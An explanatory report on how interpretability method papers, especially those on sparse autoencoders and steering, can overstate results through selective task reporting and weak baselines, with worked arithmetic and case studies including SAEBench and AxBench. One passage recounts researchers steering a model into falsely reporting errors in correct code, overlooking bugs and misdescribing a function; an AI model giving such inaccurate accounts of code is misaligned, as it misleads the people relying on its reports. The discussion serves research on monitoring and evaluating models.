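# Selective task reporting and weak baselines in interpretability method papers

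## What do interpretability method papers claim, and what should they be compared with?

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, by examining their internal workings as well as their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it appears as method papers. A method paper proposes a new way to find a concept inside a model, or to make the model express that concept, and reports experiments in which the new method does better than some alternative. Whether those results should convince someone who wants to monitor or control a model depends a good deal on which alternative was used. For example, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that plain written instructions controlled two of Google's Gemma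 models better, on average, than any technique it tested that works on the models' internals.

### Activations, detection and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. These vectors are the model's *activations*, and they are "raw" when a method uses them without further transformation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Most of the methods below work on that total.

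Take the concept "baseball". *Concept detection* means deciding, from a model's activations or from the text itself, whether the concept is present. A detector that works on activations usually gives each token a score and then combines the token scores into one score for the passage, for example by taking the highest. (A long post may mention baseball only once.)

*Steering* means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. A user asks for a poem and mentions no sport, and the edit should turn the result into a poem about baseball. The usual edit adds the same vector to the activation h at every token:

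h′ = h + αw

Here w is a direction associated with baseball and α is the steering strength. A small α leaves the poem unchanged, while a large one makes the model stray from the request. Wu and colleagues found that responses drifted further from the instruction as the strength rose, whichever steering method they used. How good a steering method looks therefore depends on the strength chosen for it.

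### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron, which is one number in a vector, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers looking for a direction for baseball often use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary without labels. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, with its own direction and its own level of activity on a given token.

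An SAE has two parts, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out in their standard form. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of activity levels, and the decoder turns the levels back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned during training. The function σ typically replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents for a single layer of one model.

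Training minimises a loss with two terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early and influential paper on the subject, uses this form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activity levels, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

To see what the second term does, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and one activation is (4, 2). The dictionary holds three directions of length 1, one along each axis and one that points at (4, 2). The decoder can rebuild the activation from the two axis directions, at levels 4 and 2, or from the diagonal direction alone, at level 4.47. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is 6λ for the pair and 4.47λ for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. If activations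 near that diagonal occur whenever the text concerns baseball, the SAE now has a baseball latent. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the levels, without making fewer latents active. Other versions replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK SAE, as *Position* (2025) explains, keeps the K largest levels and sets the rest to zero.

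Detection with an SAE is then simple, since the level of the baseball latent is the score. For steering, one can add the latent's direction to the activation, as above. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead use an edit called clamping. They encode the activation, set the chosen latent to a fixed value, decode the result, and add back the part of the original that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

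All of this assumes that somebody knows which latent represents baseball, but training produces numbered latents without names. Researchers commonly label them automatically, by having a language model read passages where a latent is highly active and write a short description of what they share. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for "mentions of living rooms" this way. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags such as "baseball" and "mlb" that people had attached to their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and matched each latent to the tag whose posts it picked out best. The choice of labelling method matters for any comparison, because an SAE with a good latent but the wrong label for it will fail a test that the latent could have passed.

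### The simple alternatives

The simplest rival needs only arithmetic. Collect passages about baseball and passages about other things, run the model on both, and subtract one average activation from the other. The result is the *difference-in-means vector*, or DiffMean:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

In the earlier toy model, each activation has two numbers. Two baseball examples lie at (3, 1) and (5, 3), so their mean is (4, 2). Two examples on other topics lie at (1, 2) and (1, 0), so their mean is (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the difference-in-means vector, (3, 1). To detect baseball, we multiply each activation by this vector, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. The baseball examples score 10 and 18 and the others score 5 and 3, so the scores separate the two groups. To steer toward baseball, we add the vector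 to an activation. This moves an activation at (1, 1), the mean for other topics, to (4, 2), the mean for baseball. In practice, Wu and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1 and choose the steering strength separately.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. Like DiffMean, it produces a direction w, but it also has a constant and converts the resulting score into a probability. Training adjusts the direction until the probabilities fit the labels. This direction can differ from DiffMean's on the same data, because DiffMean uses only the group averages, while the probe also depends on how individual examples are spread around them. On the four points above, a probe that trains long enough with no constraint on its weights turns towards (1, 0), the horizontal axis. That direction leaves a gap of 2 between the groups, while DiffMean's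 leaves about 1.6.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which makes clear that SAEs and probes are competing methods. A baseball latent and a baseball probe both multiply an activation by a direction to get a score. They differ in how the direction is found, because only the probe is trained on labelled examples of that concept.

*Prompting* works through the text given to a model rather than directly through its activations. To steer a model, one tells it to mention baseball in its answer and then adds the actual request. To detect baseball in a passage, one gives a language model the passage and asks whether baseball is in it. Fine-tuning, the other standard way to control a model, changes its weights by training it further on examples of the desired output.

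These methods ask for quite different things from the person who uses them.

| Method | Labels | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | None for training; a description or some labelled examples to pick out the right latent | Read activations on a large body of text; edit them to steer |
| DiffMean | Examples with and without the concept | Read activations; edit them to steer |
| Linear probe | Examples with and without the concept | Read activations; edit them to steer |
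| Prompting | A description of the concept | Send text and receive text |
| Fine-tuning | Example responses that show the concept | Change the weights |

DiffMean, probes, prompting and fine-tuning all require someone to choose a concept, such as baseball, in advance, but an SAE does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends SAEs for exploration for this reason, while noting that supervised methods often do better where labels exist. Losing on a list of known concepts is therefore evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but it doesn't measure how well they find concepts nobody had listed.

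### Scoring a detector

Comparisons of detectors usually report the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, suppose a baseball detector gives three baseball passages the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives two other passages 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each baseball passage with each of the others makes six pairs. The baseball passage scores higher in all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

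AUROC has the advantage of not requiring a cut-off score above which a passage counts as baseball. But it does not depend on how rare the concept is, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. For example, a detector with an AUROC above 0.95 could, at some cut-off, catch 90% of baseball passages and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 passages of which 100 concern baseball, it would flag 90 correctly and 990 wrongly.

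### Meaning and usefulness

Papers on SAEs and similar methods tend to make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a feature is meaningful, for example that a particular latent represents baseball. The other is that the method is useful, meaning it detects baseball, or steers a model on it, better than the alternatives.

A claim about what a latent means needs its own evidence. A baseball latent should be active on text about baseball and inactive elsewhere, and turning it up should make the model write about baseball. These tests need controls, but they don't need a rival method. If DiffMean also finds a good baseball direction, the latent still represents baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen separate claims about meaning from claims about steering performance. They concede that prompting still steers better than their SAE latents, and describe steering with latents as "controlled damage"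 to the model. But they value it for research, because if turning up a latent produces baseball poems, that is some evidence that its label is not just an accident of one dataset.

A claim that a method is useful can only be judged against the alternatives. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 is a good result if the best simple method reaches 0.80, but there is little reason to use it if a probe reaches 0.94 with a fraction of the compute.

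The two claims are related, though. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the right answers. They have mostly used proxies such as reconstruction error, which can improve without the SAE becoming a better explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues propose looking for a hard-to-fake advantage on a practical task, since SAEs that really pick out a model's concepts ought to help somewhere. I think this is a reasonable test of the research programme as a whole, but a weaker test of a single latent, which can be labelled correctly and still add nothing to a good probe.

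Success on a task does not settle the meaning either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that an intervention can change a model's output without matching the computation the model performs without the intervention. For claims about prediction and control, the survey calls for matched supervision, selection and baselines. In the baseball case, that means every method should get the same labelled posts and the same opportunity for tuning, and the comparison should include the strongest simple methods.

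### Three ways to get a false advantage

The main problems with comparisons of usefulness are selective task reporting and weak baselines. *Selective task reporting* means publishing results for only some of the tasks tried or available, chosen because they favour the method. For example, a detector that does well on baseball and badly on irony will look excellent if the paper reports only sports tasks. A *weak baseline* is a comparison that omits the best simple alternative, or gives it less data, information or tuning than the new method. For example, an author might test an SAE latent at twenty steering strengths but DiffMean at only one. Barez and colleagues list both problems, as cherry-picking and missing baselines, among the reasons the field needs common evaluation standards.

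A shared benchmark, with fixed tasks and scoring rules, should make it harder to choose convenient tasks or weak baselines. The remaining problem is that the people who build a benchmark often enter their own method. Wu and colleagues, for example, introduced their benchmark in the same paper as a method that did well on it, ReFT-r1, which learns detection and steering together from labelled data. People who choose the concepts, training data and scoring rule can favour their own method without noticing.

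None of these faults requires an intent to deceive. A team that has spent a year on a method knows its settings well and will look for a bug when it does badly, but has less urge to do so when the baseline does badly. Teams drop tasks from a paper because they run out of space or because an odd result looks like a mistake in the data. People who design a test tend to include the problems they have been thinking about, which are often the ones that led them to their method.

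## How does reporting only favorable tasks mislead, and how common is it?

Suppose a new detector and an old one are equally good at finding baseball, irony and six other concepts in text. A team tests both on all eight. Each test uses a limited number of passages, so each measured difference between the detectors contains some luck. Let that luck have a standard deviation of 2 points, which means that about two thirds of the differences fall between −2 and +2. The true difference is zero on every task, but the eight measured differences, sorted from best to worst, will on average look like this:

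+2.8, +1.7, +0.9, +0.3, −0.3, −0.9, −1.7, −2.8

Their mean is zero, as it should be, but the mean of the best three is 1.8. A paper that reports only those three tasks will therefore show, on average, a gain of 1.8 points for a method that is no better than its rival. If the method were really one point worse on every task, the best three would still show a gain of 0.8. (These numbers assume that the luck follows a normal distribution and is independent from task to task.)

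The problem can't be detected from the three reported results alone. A reader who assumes they are the whole experiment would calculate the standard error of their mean as 2/√3, or about 1.15 points. The gain is then 1.6 standard errors above zero, just short of the usual one-sided significance threshold of 1.645.

Testing each task for significance doesn't solve the problem either. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a gain of more than 3.3 points counts as significant, and a method that is only as good as its rival has a 5% chance of showing such a gain on any one task. The chance that none of the eight tasks shows a significant gain is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the chance that at least one does is 34%. With twenty tasks, it is 64%.

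### When tasks are correlated

Results on real tasks are often correlated. For example, if all eight concepts are sports and the labelled passages come from one website, a detector that happens to suit that website's style will do well on both baseball and cricket. If every pair of measured differences has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best three is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the gain falls from 1.8 points to 1.3, and the chance of at least one false success falls from 34% to about 22%. At a correlation of 1, the eight tasks act as one, and picking among them gains nothing.

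But correlation also makes the full set of results less informative. The mean over all eight tasks has a standard deviation of 0.7 points if the tasks are independent and 1.5 points if their correlation is 0.5. A single piece of luck may explain a method's wins on all eight sports, so a long list of similar tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, even when the team reports every task it tried.

### Other places where selection enters

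A team that tests SAEs also chooses a language model, a layer, a dictionary size and a sparsity level (L0, the average number of latents active on a token). For *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained each type of SAE at three dictionary sizes, with six target sparsity levels per size. That makes 18 SAEs of each type for each language model. If all 18 were equally good, and each score included independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be expected to score about 3.6 points above average.

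Trying 18 settings is good practice if the paper shows all of them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such a sweep because many scores depend strongly on sparsity, so a new design tested at a single level can seem better merely because it is more or less sparse than its rival. But the reported score is unreliable if a team picks the best setting by its score on the test data and reports that same score. Teams can avoid this by picking the setting on separate validation data, so that the luck that helped it win there doesn't affect the reported test score. Kantamneni and colleagues chose their probes this way, and warn that picking the best of many SAEs on test data could have misled them into thinking that SAEs beat the baselines.

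Researchers can also select which latents to report. An SAE has thousands of them, and a demonstration with one well-behaved latent shows only that one such latent exists. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, rates "a few selected examples of successful behavior modification" as weak evidence that SAE features can control a model on some task. To rate the evidence as moderate, it requires a baseline and a check on the model's other abilities.

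Discarded data is harder to judge, because authors can have good reasons to drop it. Kantamneni and colleagues disclose that they dropped some of the datasets they had collected, which is why the identification numbers of their 113 datasets run from 5 to 163. The gaps let readers see that the datasets were selected and ask how, but they don't show that anyone picked favourable ones (the main result was negative for SAEs).

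### Eight metrics for one SAE

Even with the model, the layer and the SAE fixed, a team must decide what to measure. SAEBench offers eight metrics:

| Metric | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measures how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which new passages activate it |
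| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a labelled concept on only the one, two or five most relevant latents |
| Feature absorption | Checks whether a latent for, say, "starts with S" fails on some words because other latents have taken them over |
| RAVEL | Swaps latents between two entities to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Takes a classifier of professions that has also learned gender, and tests whether removing a few latents removes the bias |
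| Targeted probe perturbation | Removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents for hazardous biology and compares the loss of that knowledge with the loss of other knowledge |

The first metric comes closest to what SAE training optimises. It compares the model's prediction error in three cases: with the activation unchanged (H), with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction (H*), and with the activation set to zero (H₀).

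loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

For example, if the model's own error is 2.5, the error with the reconstruction is 2.8, and the error with zeros is 10, the score is 7.2/7.5, or 0.96. Karvonen and colleagues say that most papers on new SAE designs mainly evaluate the trade-off between this kind of accuracy and sparsity, and that interpretability results are often secondary or inconclusive. They consider this evaluation necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, without explaining anything.

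Their results show how much the choice of metric matters. The Matryoshka SAE learns broad and narrow concepts at several levels at once. At common sparsity levels it did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption and sparse probing, but it reconstructed activations less well than two of the other designs. At L0 above 200 it was often no better than the others. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than the Gemma-2-2B used for the main results, its advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared. The oldest design, the ReLU SAE, did worse than other methods on five of the eight metrics, yet its largest versions at L0 above 200 did best at sparse probing with a single latent. A paper could make either design look good by reporting only the accurate results that favour it.

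*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much these scores vary by chance. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, ran six of its tests five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed, so any change in the score was noise from the test itself. If two SAEs are each tested once on single-latent sparse probing, their accuracy would have to differ by 3.5 points for the difference to be trustworthy. On a newer version of that test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.4 points was enough. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed required a difference of more than 8 points. The 2 points of luck in the example above are therefore realistic for the noisier metrics.

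Random variation in training also affects which method looks best. Chanin trained four slightly different variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three random seeds each. On nine of the metric settings, a different variant scored best under each seed. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A team that trains each variant once and compares them on one of the noisy metrics will find a winner mostly by chance.

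When Chanin compared SAEs of very different kinds in the same experiments, the metrics ranked them in broadly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.44 between rankings, but for the four similar variants the average was only 0.08. Most papers on SAE design compare similar variants, where the metrics are almost as independent as the tasks in the arithmetic, so each extra metric adds almost a full extra chance of a favorable result.

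It is unknown how often papers that use SAEBench report only the metrics that favor their method. Counting missing metrics would not answer this, because a paper can omit a metric for reasons unrelated to its result. Chanin, for example, advises against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. In a synthetic test where the right answer was known, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and scores on targeted probe perturbation with 50 or more latents removed fell as training went on. A paper that follows this advice will report at most six of the eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any way of combining the metrics into one overall score would need arbitrary weights, so papers can't be expected to report one instead. Every author has to choose which results go in the abstract, and showing that the choice favored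 the method would require knowing which metrics the team ran and what the results were.

### Negative results that stay unpublished

Selection can also happen between papers. Suppose twenty teams each test a method that performs only as well as its rival, and each runs one significance test on its overall result, at the 5% level. On average, one team will find a significant improvement by chance. If only that team publishes, its paper can mislead even if it reports every task, model and metric the team tried, because the other nineteen results are unpublished.

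Kantamneni and colleagues looked for earlier cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and found few. They name three: removing bias from classifiers, finding misaligned features in a model trained to predict people's preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions. They observe that these papers "all study a single example in detail" and that the baselines vary in rigour. They were also surprised to find so few negative results, and knew of only two.

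The count of three positive results and two negative ones is roughly balanced, but the small total shows that few of the many papers on SAEs had compared them with an alternative on a practical task. Researchers may have left failures unpublished, or they may have mostly been building SAEs and hardly begun to test them. The two negative papers are worth examining, partly because both report enough detail to show what a more selective version would have looked like.

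*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) separate a city's country from its continent in GPT-2 small, an old language model. Chaudhary and Geiger ran the model on a prompt about Paris but gave some of the SAE latents the values they take for Tokyo. If those latents carry only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. They used a training procedure to select which latents to swap. The score averages how often the country changed as intended and how often the continent stayed the same.

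They tested four public SAEs: one from OpenAI, one by the researcher Joseph Bloom, and two known as the Apollo SAEs. The baseline was the model's own neurons, swapped in the same way. As an upper reference they used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns its directions from labelled examples of this very task. The scores for changing the country were:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
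| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the OpenAI SAE performs about as well as the neurons, and that no SAE comes near DAS. But a paper that tested only the OpenAI SAE at layer 1 could have reported that it beat the neurons by two points. The test set had 320 pairs of prompts built from just 40 cities, so a two-point difference could easily be luck. The small sample also limits the negative result, as does testing only two attributes of cities in one small model. However, Chaudhary and Geiger deliberately made the task easy for the SAEs, for example by using only cities whose names are a single token.

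Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) report the other negative result in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamped them to a negative value whenever they became active. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, keeping only the 13.5% of 1,273 that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This excluded lucky guesses, which involve no knowledge to remove.

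Farrell and colleagues first suppressed a single SAE latent that was active on text about evolution and natural selection. This changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices, with very little damage elsewhere. They call this a proof of concept. They then suppressed 10, 20 or 50 latents at once and compared the results with those of an existing fine-tuning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Both methods removed similar amounts of biology knowledge, but the SAE method did more harm to the model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions. On ordinary web text, however, the SAE method seemed to raise prediction error less than RMU did. Measuring side effects only on web text would therefore have favoured the SAE method.

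The choice of model also mattered. Farrell and colleagues tested whether unlearning depended on the particular directions of the biology latents, or whether any large disturbance at the right moment would work. They kept the trigger but replaced the directions with random ones. Unlearning became much worse on the newer Gemma model, so the directions mattered there, but the random directions worked just as well on the older one. Testing only one of these models would have supported a confident conclusion that the other contradicts.

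That paper's abstract reports a positive finding about single latents as well as the unfavourable comparison with RMU, so "negative" describes only part of its results. The paper also didn't settle the question, since *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success for a related technique in its title.

Negative results have become easier to find since then. Besides the work of Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, Chanin cites a 2025 report in which a Google DeepMind team published negative results for SAEs and explained that it was making SAE research a lower priority. Prominent researchers can evidently publish failures of this method, but nobody knows how many students had an SAE experiment fail and moved on to another topic without publishing it.

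### Measured rates in two other fields

Researchers have counted how often papers report favorable results in two other areas of machine learning. One area aims to use neural networks to approximate solutions to partial differential equations, such as those describing how fluids move, faster than standard numerical methods can. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed, with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, 4 reported doing worse, and 2 had similar or mixed results.

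They then checked whether the 76 winning comparisons were fair, using two conditions. First, the comparison had to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. Second, the standard method had to be efficient for the equation in question. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one condition. When they repeated the main results of ten articles with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven.

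They had two kinds of evidence for selective reporting. First, they drew a random sample of articles from the wider field and found 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results. Second, they compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles on another technique, physics-informed neural networks, which experts know to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Of the 76 winning articles, 61 gave their relative speed in the abstract. Only 5 of the 60 articles on the slower technique gave relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere.

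Some articles gave running times for only some equations, or highlighted only the equation on which the method did best. Others compared the method with a strong baseline in the main text but a weak one in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim call all this evidence of biased reporting rather than proof. The comparison between the two groups of articles is open to some doubt, because people who work on physics-informed networks may leave out speed because they are interested in something else, such as estimating unknown quantities from data. Either way, a reader who wants to know which solver to use is misinformed.

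The other area is recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reviewed four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a deep learning method for producing a ranked list of recommendations. They counted only 7 as reproducible, meaning that the code worked with minimal changes and at least one dataset was available with a known split into training and test data. They reran each of the 7 methods on its paper's own data, with the same evaluation procedure, and compared it with simple baselines that they had tuned carefully. The simple baselines often beat 6 of the 7. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

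One of their cases combines a missing baseline with an unusual task. The original paper reported that a neural method called collaborative memory networks beat all its rivals on three datasets, but did not say how it had tuned those rivals. On two of the datasets, tuned methods that simply look for similar users or items did better. On the third, the neural method clearly beat them, putting the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, against 38% for the best of them. But showing every user the five most popular items, which the original paper had not tried, succeeded 54% of the time.

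*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), the enlarged version of the study, reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible methods. Both counts leave out the papers that nobody could reproduce, which may have been better or worse.

These percentages do not transfer to interpretability. Most of them measure weak baselines rather than omitted tasks, and only the counts of abstracts and speed reports in McGreivy and Hakim bear on selective reporting. The two fields also have clearer standards of success than interpretability does. A solver should be fast at a given accuracy, and a recommender should put the right item near the top. A paper on SAEs may claim only that its latents are meaningful, which doesn't require a comparison with another method.

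But the causes that McGreivy and Hakim suggest also apply outside fluids research. Researchers make many free choices after seeing results, and journals, conferences and employers reward positive findings. An SAE researcher who chooses among 18 settings and eight metrics has at least as much freedom as someone choosing among equations. So it is reasonable to expect some selective reporting in interpretability, but not to discount every result by a fixed amount.

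Their approach would also work here, and the test could be more direct. When authors have released their SAEs, anyone can run the SAEBench metrics that a paper leaves out. If the SAEs consistently did worse against rivals on the omitted metrics than on the reported ones, that would be good evidence of selective reporting, without any need to guess at motives.

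## What did AxBench test, and what did it find?

AxBench tests whether methods that work on a model's activations can compete with prompting and fine-tuning. Two well-known earlier papers on steering show why it was needed.

### Comparisons in earlier steering papers

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its highest normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With a latent for errors in code, they could make the model report an error in a correct program or overlook a bug in a faulty one. When they increased the activation of a latent for addition while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function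 returns a sum.

Each of these experiments compares the steered output with the model's default output for the same prompt. This suits Templeton and colleagues' stated purpose, which is to check that their description of a latent matches its effect on the model. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents easier to interpret. But neither comparison shows whether clamping a latent works better than asking the model to talk about the bridge. They call steering "remarkably effective at modifying model outputs", and it is clearly effective compared with not steering.

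*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) did compare one of its methods with prompting, but for reading a concept from the model rather than for steering. The method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), uses a template to turn each example into a question about the concept, such as how truthful a statement is, and records the model's activations. It then takes differences between pairs of activations and uses principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels, to find the direction along which these differences vary most.

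They tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard way to score a model on its multiple-choice version is to see which answer the model finds most probable. Zou and colleagues added a second baseline, a prompt that asks the model to describe how truthful an answer is in one of seven set expressions. They converted these into numbers from −1 to 1 and averaged them by probability. The percentages of correct answers for three sizes of Llama 2, a model from Meta, were:

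| Model size | Standard scoring | Rating prompt | LAT, with three sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

With its best set of examples, LAT beats standard scoring by 28 points on average but the rating prompt by only 13.5, so a simple change to the prompt removed about half the advantage. On the 13-billion-parameter model, LAT did slightly worse than the rating prompt with one of its three example sets. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap further. LAT also used a few labelled examples to choose the best layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true".

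For steering, Zou and colleagues use "baseline" to mean a technique they propose themselves as a starting point for later research, rather than a rival method. They propose three. The first adds the direction found by LAT, the second adds the difference between the model's activations under two opposite prompts, and the third trains a small addition to the model's weights so that its activations shift in the desired direction. Readers of papers like this should check which meaning of "baseline" is intended.

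Wu and colleagues say that before AxBench, no single test could show which approach worked best. They write that earlier evaluations of steering covered a narrow set of tasks or had the model continue a fixed opening. They wanted to test many different concepts on ordinary requests and to include prompting and fine-tuning in the comparison.

### The concepts and the examples

AxBench covers four sites, which are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The models have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and both were trained to follow instructions.

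Each site has 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues took from lists of labels for SAE latents at that layer. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. Using these labels should help the SAEs, because a labelling procedure had already matched every concept to a latent, while DiffMean and the probe had to learn each concept from examples.

The examples are synthetic. For each concept, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini wrote responses to ordinary instructions. Half of the 144 training examples contain the concept. For baseball, a positive example might pair an instruction to explain compound interest with an explanation that uses a player's batting average. A negative example would be a normal answer to some other instruction.

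The test data for detection also contain *hard negatives*, which are passages that use a word associated with the concept in an unrelated sense. To make these, the language model lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes passages that use another meaning. For baseball, it might list "pitch" and write about a sales pitch. A detector that reacts only to the word "pitch" will give that passage a high score. The training data contain no hard negatives, so a method can't learn to handle them from examples.

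The methods receive different information about the concept:

- DiffMean and the linear probe learn a direction from the 144 examples, as does ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method.
- The SAE uses no examples. The tester simply takes the latent whose label supplied the concept.
- A second version of the SAE uses the 144 examples to choose a latent. It computes the AUROC of every latent in the dictionary on the training data and keeps the best.
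- For prompting, a language model turns the description of the concept into an instruction, which goes in front of the user's request.
- Fine-tuning uses the responses that contain the concept. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. LoRA, a cheaper alternative, trains small matrices that it adds to the existing weights, and LoReFT leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations.

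Wu and colleagues also tested LAT, plain PCA, and a bag-of-words classifier. The classifier, which doesn't use the model, counts how often each word occurs in a passage and learns from the training examples which words indicate the concept.

### How a steered response gets its score

To test steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of typical requests to an assistant. The instructions don't have to relate to the concept. The model answers each one while the method steers the answer toward the concept.

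An *LLM judge*, which is a language model that grades the outputs of another according to written criteria, then gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

| Score | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Concept | How fully does the response incorporate the concept? |
| Instruction | How closely does the response relate to the request? |
| Fluency | How natural and free of errors is the language? |

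The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A response that includes plenty of baseball, relates only loosely to the request and is fluent gets 2, 1 and 2, so its overall score is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5.

The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a method scores above zero only if it adds the concept while keeping the response on topic and readable. An ordinary average would give credit to methods that fail to do this. A normal answer without the concept would receive 0 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for readability, averaging 1.33. A response that only repeats "baseball" would receive 2, 0 and 0, averaging 0.67.

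The formula has only five possible results. Three scores of 1 give 1, two scores of 1 and a 2 give 1.2, one score of 1 and two of 2 give 1.5, and three scores of 2 give 2. If any score is 0, the result is 0. Since no response can score between 0 and 1, a method that averages 0.2 must have failed completely on at least one of the three criteria in at least 80% of its responses, rather than steering most of them slightly.

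The judge's instruction score measures whether a response is on the topic of the request, not whether it is correct or useful, so steering that made the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to state falsehoods would go largely undetected. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which had also written the training examples. It may therefore give higher scores to responses that express a concept the way it would, which would help the methods that learned to imitate those examples.

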